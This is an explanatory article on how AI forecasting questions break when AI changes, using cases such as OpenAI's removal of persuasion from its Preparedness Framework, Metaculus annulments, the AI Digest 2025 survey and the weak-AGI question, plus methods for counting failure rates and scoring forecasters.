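# How AI forecasting questions break when the technology changes category

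## How a forecasting question works and how a change in AI can break it

A forecasting question pairs a question about a future event with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding the answer. People assign probabilities to the possible answers, and after the event someone applies the rules and scores the forecasts. Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and research groups run many such questions on artificial intelligence, such as how high models will score on a certain test or how much AI companies will earn. Question writers have to rely on the words, tests and data available at the time. By the time the answer is due, developers may be building, using or measuring AI differently, and the rules may no longer fit the technology.

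This happened in 2025 to a question about persuasion. In the winter of 2024–25 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, collected forecasts for the coming year from 421 people. One question concerned the Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates the dangerous abilities of its models. As worded in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the question was whether OpenAI would report, as of 31 December 2025, an AI system with a "pre-mitigation" score (one that ignores safeguards) of High or above on persuasion. OpenAI's o1-preview model had scored Medium. The median forecast was 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results.

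On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework and removed persuasion, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The new text, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit, a reason unrelated to whether the models had become more persuasive. The survey's final results list the question as "N/A (Category removed)".

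The survey's organisers presumably wanted to know whether AI would become dangerously good at changing people's minds. They could observe a label in one company's document, which served as a proxy, or observable stand-in, for this target. The target remained after the label disappeared; Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion when the new framework appeared.

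Question writers accept proxies because what they most want to know is hard to check on a fixed date. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because rigorous answers to the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to arrive. Question writers also choose proxies for convenience. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the survey, would like to track where AI ranks among the public's concerns but knows of no regular poll on that, so Cotra forecasts the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, and calls it "a bit of an awkward metric". Even a proxy that survives a change in AI may be weak evidence about its target. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, is meant to track the automation of AI research. Epoch AI warns that the benchmark's tasks are far tidier than real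 research, so a high score does not imply that AI can do the job.

### From draft to score

A question's stages are easiest to follow on Metaculus, an online platform where people enter probabilities instead of placing bets. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, any user can propose a question, and moderators select the better proposals and edit them. Forecasting begins on the open date. From then on, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the text, because new wording could change what earlier forecasters thought they were predicting. Nobody can update a forecast after the close date. The resolution date is the author's non-binding estimate of when the answer will be clear. An administrator then compares events with the question's criteria and enters the answer.

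Once a question's answer is known, forecasts can be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the answer is Yes and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it is No. A cancelled question produces no score, which leaves less evidence for comparing forecasts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that each question reveals only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%.

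Platforms differ mainly in who decides the answer. On Manifold, which uses play money, the question's creator decides. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, creators can use their own judgement and even settle at a percentage between Yes and No, but only moderators or staff can cancel a question and return the stakes. On Polymarket, where winning tokens pay out a dollar each, anyone may propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to challenge it. If a second proposal is also challenged, holders of a separate cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome. The written rules outrank the market's title, so two markets on the same subject can settle differently. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) gives the example of two markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi, a rival exchange, uses the reading from Central Park,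 while Polymarket uses the one from LaGuardia Airport.

In expert surveys, the organisers usually settle the questions themselves, sometimes years later. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people in 2022, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Some surveys instead settle a question by asking the experts. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched the state of AI. The average prediction for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported such figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

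Every platform needs a way to close a question when no answer fits. Metaculus uses two labels, "Ambiguous" and "Annulled", and doesn't score questions that receive either one. "Ambiguous" is for cases where the facts are unclear. An example is a question about whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. Enough soldiers had probably entered to meet the criteria, but no evidence settled the matter. "Annulled" is for cases where the facts are clear but the question's criteria didn't cover what happened, or events overturned an assumption behind them. Until April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both kinds of case.

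By these definitions the persuasion question belongs under Annulled, because nobody doubted what OpenAI had done. Its organisers nevertheless wrote "AMBIGUOUS" when they announced the problem in May 2025. The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. Metaculus lists a similar question as Ambiguous. It asked about the average price of a ransomware kit, and it failed when Microsoft dropped the figure from its annual report. Ransomware kits still had a price, though nobody published it, whereas a "High" persuasion rating exists only if OpenAI awards one.

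### What a question depends on

A category change is a change in what AI systems are, how developers build them or how people use them, after which a question's terms no longer refer to what its author meant. Sometimes it affects the terms directly, and sometimes it acts through the institutions that measure AI. For example, OpenAI said it revised its framework partly because of advances in reasoning and increasingly "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks on their own. Every question depends on five things, and the AI Digest survey alone shows how each can change within about a year.

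- The system, or whose results count. The survey's revenue question covered OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because they sold only AI. Then xAI acquired the social network X, and its revenue came to include money that had nothing to do with AI.
- The achievement, or what the system must do and under what conditions. OpenAI's o3 model scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, but with the best of five attempts at each. The organisers accepted only single attempts.
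- The test. OSWorld measures how well AI operates a computer, and in July 2025 an update changed most of its tasks.
- The threshold. OpenAI's revision kept only the levels High and Critical, so after April 2025 no model could newly reach "Medium". Two other questions in the survey hinged on that level, and they resolved Yes because OpenAI's models had reached it before the switch.
- The resolution source, meaning the website, dataset, organisation or panel whose statement settles the question. For persuasion this was OpenAI's published rating, and OpenAI stopped issuing one.

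These five can fail separately. The organisers foresaw that the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, might change, so they tied their question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024. This keeps the test fixed but doesn't protect the other four. A question can specify the exact version of its benchmark and still leave unclear whether a system that makes a thousand attempts at a problem has "solved" it.

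### Four ways to fail

A voided question ends without an answer, and no forecast on it counts. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 machine-written questions, three needed annulment, each because its data source was unavailable. Voiding can also bias which forecasts get scored. If OpenAI had rated a model High on persuasion in March 2025, the survey's question would have resolved Yes. Once the category was gone, people who had given a low probability could no longer get credit for it. To avoid a similar bias, Metaculus annuls any question that has no workable way to resolve No, even if an event occurs that would have meant Yes, because forecasters would otherwise learn to lean towards Yes.

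A question is disputed when people read the same criteria and reach different answers. Formal disputes are rare on prediction markets. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counts 1,634 among 529,408 markets. But questions about AI can easily lead to them. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes a market on AI rankings from its trading experiment because plausible rankings, such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis, can differ on the same day, so the outcome depends on which source the operator chooses. The persuasion question could have started a dispute too. Its literal wording gives the answer No, because OpenAI did not report a High score on persuasion by the end of 2025. Metaculus says that it follows the written text wherever possible, which supports that answer. But it also annuls questions whose key assumptions have failed, which is a reason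 to annul this one.

Other questions are never settled. The survey's organisers had also posted the persuasion question on Metaculus, where it was due to resolve on 1 January 2026 (Metaculus, 2024). In July 2026 the page, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, still showed a 15% chance and no resolution. The survey had voided the identically worded question, but a reader who came across the Metaculus page could easily have taken the 15% for a live forecast.

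In the last kind of failure, a question resolves without dispute, but readers misunderstand what the result shows about the target. OSWorld comes close to this. Computer science students had completed 72.4% of the test's original 369 tasks, a figure the survey gave to forecasters, and the question resolved at 72.6%. Most of the tasks had changed since the students took the test, so the two figures are not comparable and do not show that AI had matched the students by the end of 2025. The RE-Bench result has a smaller flaw of the same kind, because the question specified the original seven tasks but the score used to resolve it came from five.

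Misleading answers are the hardest failures to notice. A voided question leaves a gap in the results table and an unsettled one has an overdue date, but a misleading answer is recorded like any other and counts towards forecasters' scores and track records. Forecasters who did well have no reason to complain, and complaints from those who did badly will seem self-interested. To find the fault, someone has to check whether the proxy still tracked the target on the day of resolution. If the organisers had settled the persuasion question as No, a later reader would probably have concluded that persuasive ability stayed below OpenAI's danger line in 2025, even though OpenAI had stopped rating it in April.

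### Poor drafting and poor forecasting

Some questions break for reasons other than a category change. Metaculus had to void a question on the Google Trends index for Substack, a newsletter service, because the index depends on the range of dates a user selects and the author had not given one. Another question, on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", failed because researchers define ignition in different ways. A careful reader could have found both faults on the day the questions opened. That reader would have found no such fault in the persuasion question, because in December 2024 OpenAI had a published scorecard with a row for persuasion, and the question clearly referred to it.

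Despite this distinction, the author is still partly responsible. Nobody could have known that OpenAI would drop persuasion in April, but the author could have foreseen that a company might revise its own safety document within a year. A one-sentence fallback clause, which states in advance what happens if a test, source or term disappears or changes, would have covered this case. Metaculus calls it best practice to say what happens when a question's assumptions fail, but concedes that authors often do not, because such failures are hard to anticipate and become harder over longer time horizons.

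Ordinary forecasting error is a separate case, in which the question's terms still apply but the forecasters are wrong. The median forecast for the best Cybench score in 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. As Cotra notes, that score came from 39 of the 40 tasks, which hardly changes its meaning. The question worked as intended, since the result showed that forecasters had underestimated the models.

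Forecasters can also predict an event well but misjudge the ruling. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter did not meet the criteria. The market then resolved against them. A statistical test of trading skill classes these traders as unskilled, although they were responding sensibly to public information about an unclear rule. The paper identifies no method for distinguishing mistakes about the event from mistakes about the ruling. After AI changes category, a bad forecasting score may likewise reflect a wrong view of the technology or only a wrong guess about how someone would interpret the question's outdated wording.

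## How often AI questions have failed, and how to count the failures

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions over its history, according to Bosse and colleagues, who compared their own machine-written questions against that rate. The figure covers every topic on the site, so the rate for AI questions could be higher or lower.

An annulment rate also depends on how carefully someone checks for faults. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions due by the end of 2025 and had AI agents settle them. The agents annulled five, or 0.3%, and caught only one of the three faulty questions that the human expert found in the sample of 100. The agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none on their own, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. The researchers used the expert's three in 100 to estimate a true rate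 of 3.9%, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%. That range includes Metaculus' 8%, so the sample is too small to show that the machine-written questions had fewer faults than Metaculus' questions.

One of the three faults arose because a US government shutdown halted the data collection that the question relied on, which no drafter could have prevented. The other two questions named sources that did not publish the required figures, and a drafter could have found that out in advance.

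### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a large set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto does not say how many of the other 42 were faulty and how many were not yet due. The questions ran from six months to more than six years. Metaculus' *Contests* lists a "Deep Learning Round" of 30 questions, which began in February 2021 and covered horizons of two years and of six years or more, so the longer questions cannot come due before 2027. The tournament's failure rate as of June 2023 was therefore between zero and just under 38% (42 out of 111).

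Even the total number of questions depends on how you count them. The contest page gives 29, 29 and 30 questions for the three rounds, or 88 altogether. Some questions asked for a separate answer on each of several dates, which probably explains why Prieto counts 111.

Forecasters also had little financial reason to press for answers to the long questions. Under the rules of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, entrants had to answer every question in a round to qualify for prizes, but questions running past about mid-February 2022 did not count towards their performance. The organisers said these might be the most important questions for understanding the future of AI.

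Prieto scored the 69 resolved questions with a logarithmic score. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range of answers gets zero, and a higher score is better. The average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. Results differed by type of question:

| Type of question | Resolved | Median score | Outcome compared with forecast |
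|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | 32 | 0.63 | Faster progress |
| Numbers of research papers | 17 | 1.10 | Fewer papers |
| Computing power and its price | 10 | 0.87 | Slower progress |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 1.70 | Slightly lower, but within chance |

The scores depend partly on how wide a range the question's author allowed, so comparisons between question types are rough. The direction of the errors is clearer. Prieto measured it by checking where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasters have no bias, a quarter of outcomes should fall in each quarter of the distribution. Of the 32 benchmark results, 15 fell in the quarter that represented the fastest progress, almost twice the expected eight. Forecasts of the numbers of papers erred the other way, with 15 of 17 outcomes below the median forecast. When the results were pooled, these errors cancelled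 out and the tournament showed no bias.

Four questions had a large effect on the average. Two asked for the best score by a machine-learning model on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The answer, 43,791, was the lowest value the questions allowed, and forecasters who had put a lot of probability near that limit earned two of the tournament's four highest scores. Without those two questions, the average falls from 0.70 to about 0.54. Two other questions, on graphics-card performance per dollar, produced the two worst scores. Card prices soared during the pandemic, and by January 2022 performance per dollar was about a third of the median forecast. Without those two questions, the average rises to about 0.93. The graphics-card questions resolved correctly and belong in the record, but failing to predict a hardware shortage reveals little about how well the forecasters understood AI.

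### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey is easier to count, because every question was due at the end of 2025. It had 11 questions. The organisers voided the one on persuasion and settled the other ten, a void rate of 9%. The 421 respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Six of the questions were:

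| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
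| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters did well on benchmarks overall. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast was about half the true figure for revenue and more than three times the true figure for public concern. OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from Medium to High, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

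The table's starting and final FrontierMath scores come from different organizations. OpenAI got the starting 24% in its own test of its o3 model, while Epoch AI got the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was only 18.7%, so by its measurements models improved by 22 percentage points after o3, compared with less than 17 in the table.

The revenue question had a similar fault. OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion dated from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the later figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for perhaps $3 billion of a $14 billion shortfall. The rest was a real forecasting error, since revenue grew about 4.8 times. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained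 the answer 87% of the time on RE-Bench but only 58% of the time on revenue.

This matters for the choice between questions that resolve cleanly and questions that people care about. The revenue question had some of the loosest terms in the survey after xAI took over X, but it also produced what Epoch AI called the most striking result. An author who insisted on completely precise terms would probably have dropped it and lost the survey's best evidence that AI was spreading through the economy faster than even its enthusiasts expected.

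The benchmark questions, by contrast, did little to settle the respondents' main disagreement. People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 scored about the same on them as people who expected it later, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect test scores to rise quickly and still doubt that higher scores bring such machines much closer. One survey with a single revenue question can't establish a general trade-off, and some of the benchmark questions had problems too. But even a clear answer can be nearly worthless. *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), a question on the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open, named six AI developers as possible winners of a reasoning contest, but the answer was "Another organization".

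### Questions that are pending or overdue

Only 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (22%) have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the next group to resolve in 2030, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists no question that came due but could not be settled.

On the AI questions that did resolve, forecasters badly underestimated progress. The tournament included both specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

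The pending questions may be harder to settle than the early ones. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer depends on his willingness to make a statement, whereas the benchmark questions needed only a published score. A low failure rate among the first 38 questions would be weak evidence of a low rate among the remaining 134.

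A question can also become overdue when its answer is easy to find. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was due to resolve on 29 August 2025 and was still unresolved in October. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), about the MMLU test of general knowledge, was due on 30 June and still unresolved in November. The Forecasting Research Institute had already scored its own forecasts about both tests. Probably nobody had got round to entering the answers on Metaculus.

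### Ten questions that went wrong

The two overdue questions, the persuasion question and seven others are a small convenience sample of failures and near-failures, so the proportions in it can't be used as rates for AI questions in general.

Metaculus annulled a question titled "When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?", which had attracted 185 forecasters and a median answer of August 2032. The subject was still relevant, because *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly tournaments in which Metaculus' professional forecasters beat AI systems every time, and the professionals were still ahead in May 2026. The title leaves "humans" undefined. It could mean an average user, the combined forecast of the whole community or the best professionals, and an AI system could pass these at very different times. A newer Metaculus question specifies professionals,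 a tournament and a deadline of 2030.

The Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was meant to prevent this kind of failure. It named the community's forecast as the opponent and allowed any supporting software around the model. If nobody had run a decisive test by the end of 2025, the market would resolve to its author's probability that an existing system could win. That rule guarantees an answer, but traders then have to predict the author's opinion as well as the technology.

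Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether people could place such an order through a major AI interface before 2026. It was part of the yearly forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The question opened on 10 January 2025, and Metaculus annulled it on 30 January, when 1,300 forecasters collectively put the chance at 75%. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten blamed the lack of "all the necessary carve-outs and caveats", and a failure after 20 days does suggest poor drafting. But OpenAI had also released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, on 23 January. An agent that can use any website might order a coffee without Starbucks or OpenAI building a feature for it, which would make a question written with a dedicated feature in mind hard to settle. If that was the problem, a category change broke the question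 within two weeks of its opening.

The cause of failure is even less certain for Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which concerned models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Metaculus annulled the question when the community forecast was at 90%. Its resolution depended on an official finding, which the government might never issue even if several companies had passed the threshold.

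Other questions ran into trouble without being voided. Traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving problems from a past contest that it had not seen. On another Manifold market, *What will be the best performance*, traders worried that nobody would run the old version of OSWorld once a new one existed. Manifold then settled the version of this market that paid real prizes as "partial" because the company was ending all such markets, but the play-money version continued. In the Metaculus tournament, a question about the language benchmark WikiText-103 excluded models trained in certain ways, but the best-known public leaderboard included them, so forecasters struggled to find the right figures.

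| Question | What happened | What gave way | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's persuasion rating | Void | Resolution source | Category change, acting through OpenAI's revised framework |
| US finding on 10²⁶ operations | Void | Resolution source | Unclear |
| AI better than humans on Metaculus | Void | Achievement | Unclear, possibly drafting |
| Starbucks order through AI | Void | Achievement | Drafting, perhaps exposed by browser agents |
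| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Disputed terms | Achievement | Drafting |
| WikiText-103 | Resolved after confusion | System | Drafting |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Resolved at the edge of its range | Threshold | Drafting |
| OSWorld on Manifold | Prize version closed early | Test, then the platform | New test version and a business decision |
| MATH | Overdue | Nothing in the question | Late administration |
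| MMLU | Overdue | Nothing in the question | Late administration |

Only the persuasion question clearly failed because of a category change. At least three of the others failed because of how they were drafted. This count may understate the risk from changes in the technology, because such changes have more time to affect long-running questions, and many of the longest AI questions have not yet reached their deadlines.

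### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a platform has posted 100 AI questions, of which 40 are not yet due. Of the 60 that are due, it has settled 45, voided six and left nine overdue. The same record gives several "failure rates":

- 6%, if the six voided questions are divided by all 100;
- 10%, if they are divided by the 60 that are due;
- 12%, if they are divided by the 51 that the platform has closed;
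- 25%, if the nine overdue questions count as failures too, again out of 60.

The 6% figure is too low because it counts 40 untested questions as successes. The 12% figure leaves out overdue questions, so a platform can change it by resolving questions slowly. The right denominator is the number of questions due. The void rate (10%) and the overdue rate (15%) are best reported separately, because overdue questions may still get an answer and usually need more staff time rather than better wording.

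It is better to group questions by their original due date and to count those that end early, whether void or settled, only when the whole group comes due. Metaculus annulled the Starbucks question 11 months before its deadline, and a count made in February 2025 that included it but left out every other question due that December would have greatly overstated the failure rate. "When will" questions often have no natural due date, so a count should list them separately or use the last date on their answer scale.

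These figures don't include questions that settled with misleading answers, so anyone counting failures should also check a sample of settled questions. In the AI Digest survey, the results for OSWorld, RE-Bench and revenue no longer measured quite what the questions had described. Including the persuasion question, the only one voided, four of the 11 questions had terms that had shifted by the end of the year.

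### Judging forecasters

A forecaster's score usually covers only the questions that resolved, and the choice of questions can change how accurate the forecaster appears. In 2023 Metaculus responded to a claim that its community's AI forecasts were "near chance". The claim was based on a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of Metaculus's yes-or-no AI questions, close to the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. On all 64 of those yes-or-no questions that had resolved, the community scored better, at 0.207.

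The fuller sample still leaves out the void questions. Suppose there were six, and the community had given each event a 75% chance, as it did with the Starbucks order. If all six events had happened, the average score over 70 questions would be about 0.19, and if none had, about 0.24. No one can recover the missing outcomes, but an analyst can publish this range next to the usual score. When the range is wide, the ranking of two forecasters may depend on which questions broke.

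Questions that resolve early are also a poor sample of the rest. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* collected all 259 AI questions on the site in 2021, of which 64 had resolved, according to Prieto. It found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress. Two years later, Prieto found that they had expected too little on benchmarks. Prieto also found no loss of accuracy on longer questions, but could only compare horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years, because the six-year questions had not yet resolved. In the existential-risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so those early scores are little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

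## Saying which systems and achievements count

Question writers have to specify which AI systems count and what those systems must do. Their wording relies on assumptions about how developers build AI, which they often don't notice. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), on which about 1,800 people have forecast, contains several such assumptions. People often quote its median as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its criteria, however, are four tests that made sense in January 2020.

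### Four tests for one system

The question's author, Anthony, chose tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The first is a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted by text with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. The contest last ran in 2019, before the question opened, and nobody ever won the silver medal. Entrants built chatbots solely to pass as human, whereas developers have since trained commercial models to say that they are AI and to refuse certain requests. A judge can therefore expose a commercial model by asking it to break its company's rules. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen avoided this problem by telling OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona. In five-minute conversations, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Whether that result meets the criterion depends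 on what "reliably" means and how skilled the judges have to be.

The second test is a score of at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, a larger set of problems. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Researchers designed the challenge to defeat programs that relied on statistics about words, but language models trained on enormous amounts of text later became good at it. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original challenge and at most 78% on WinoGrande, although observers usually credit it with passing. GPT-4 reached only 87.5% on WinoGrande. Today's models would very probably pass, but developers have largely stopped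 reporting the score.

For the third test, a system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam. In 2016 that meant 600 points out of 800. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. This limit was reasonable when researchers assembled a training set for each task and knew what was in it. Developers now train models on much of the public internet, which contains many old SAT papers, and don't publish a list of the training data. GPT-4's score of about 700 in 2023, reported by OpenAI, is high enough, but its training data probably included more than nine exams, which would make it ineligible on a strict reading.

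The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores 24 rooms under a pyramid. The system must learn to explore all of them from the screen image, using the standard controls, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The author evidently had reinforcement learning in mind, in which a program improves by trial and error. Such programs struggled with this game for years because it rarely awards points. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the average human score in 2020, but only after far more than 100 hours of play, so the limit tested whether a machine could learn about as fast as a person. The limit no longer measures speed of learning if a language model has read walkthroughs beforehand, as it may have. It is also unclear how to count the hours if someone pauses the game while the model thinks.

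In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick counted three of the four tests as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. A month later, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) repeated the tally but changed the SAT criterion from the 75th percentile to "approximately 75%" accuracy.

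The tally lists three models, but the criteria require a single "unified" system. Such a system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. In 2020 this rule excluded the obvious trick of putting four specialised programs behind one interface. General-purpose models have made that trick unnecessary for the first three tests. But for the game, an agent might write a separate program to control the player, and the rule doesn't make clear whether that program is part of the unified system.

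### Why the date kept moving

While observers were counting three tests out of four, forecasters moved their median later.

| When | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | – |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

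For a year, the predicted date stayed roughly two years away. It was still two years away when Metaculus showed the June 2026 figure, and then it moved more than nine months earlier. The question was still open in the latest of these Metaculus listings, where it had 682 comments.

One explanation is that AI agents were bad at games. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes how the AI Digest gave seven agents, including GPT-5, a Linux computer each and a week to complete as many games as possible. They completed none. Claude had made progress in a Pokémon game by then, but it used tools made for that game, such as one that found paths across the map.

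This explanation became much weaker in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* in Tom's Hardware. It also won NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. Neither result satisfies the Atari criterion. NetHack is turn-based, for example, so it doesn't test the well-timed jumps that Montezuma's Revenge requires. But a developer with a model this capable could presumably make a serious attempt at the Atari game.

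Nobody has much reason to make a valid attempt at Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers treated the game as a milestone while reinforcement learning was failing at it, but a developer who wants publicity today will choose a game that more people play. A valid attempt would also require someone to restrict the model to screen images, log its playing time and check all 24 rooms. The forecasting question provides a small incentive. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a hobbyist's tests of OpenAI's browser agent on games, which the question partly prompted, and calls the question "resolved in spirit" since GPT-3 and Agent57.

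A related question gives some evidence about how much of the delay comes from the game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of play, and in November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026. The median for weakly general AI at about that time was almost 18 months later, although learning the game in 30 minutes should be harder than learning it in 100 hours. Either forecasters saw other obstacles in the broader question, such as the "unified" rule, or the 62 people on the narrower question were more optimistic than the 1,700 on the broader one. At least one trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of the game and the "unified system" requirement.

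The median date for the 30-minute question has also moved later. Metaculus displayed it as July 2025 in December 2024 and as February 2026 in August 2025. Both times, forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some had probably neglected to update, but others may have believed that AI could already do it and that nobody had checked.

Most likely, weak agents explain much of the delay up to early 2026, and a lack of interest in the test explains more of it since then. The question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200, so no deadline forces anyone to run the test or make a ruling.

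The delay also affects other forecasts. In a separate Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and their median is 28. If the weak AGI date comes from the broader question, which resolves two years late because nobody tested a system on an Atari game, the measured gap will be two years too short. A reader could then mistake a delay in testing for a sudden acceleration in AI.

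### Clauses that prescribe a method

Several of these difficulties come from method clauses, which specify how a system must produce a result. The limits on SAT exams and hours of play are examples. Authors add such clauses to exclude achievements that would satisfy the wording without showing much about the target. The clauses cause problems when developers reach the same result in a way the author didn't consider.

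A 2016 survey of AI experts shows how such clauses can become hard to apply as the technology changes. The experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones, and in early 2023 an analyst checked which had been met. One milestone was to sort lists of numbers much longer than those used in training, and its wording called for a particular kind of neural network. The analyst counted it as met because a sorting program that used machine learning had averaged 3.38 times the speed of a standard C++ routine on up to a billion numbers. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, at first considered the milestone unmet because the program didn't work the way the survey described. The researcher later deferred to the analyst but still thought a language model should not count.

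Another milestone required a system to write readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a common way to sort a list, when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI's Codex could write such code easily, but it had trained on public programs that included many versions of quicksort. The analyst argued that "given" referred to what the system received when it did the task, not to its training. The analyst cited a milestone about the video game StarCraft II, in which the system was "given a video of the screen" but could surely train on more than that. Whoever wrote the quicksort milestone in 2016 had little reason to separate the two readings, because nobody had yet trained a model on most of the world's public code.

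The disputes changed individual rulings more than the overall result. The analyst found that 10 milestones had happened, compared with the nine the experts had expected, and gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21. If every forecast had been later or earlier by a factor of 1.5, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.29, respectively. A more generous count, which accepted that a chatbot could write a good high-school essay, gave 11 milestones and a score of 0.24, against 0.29 for both sets of shifted forecasts. The experts' actual forecasts therefore scored better than the shifted ones under both counts. The ruling on the Python milestone, however, depended on the meaning of "given".

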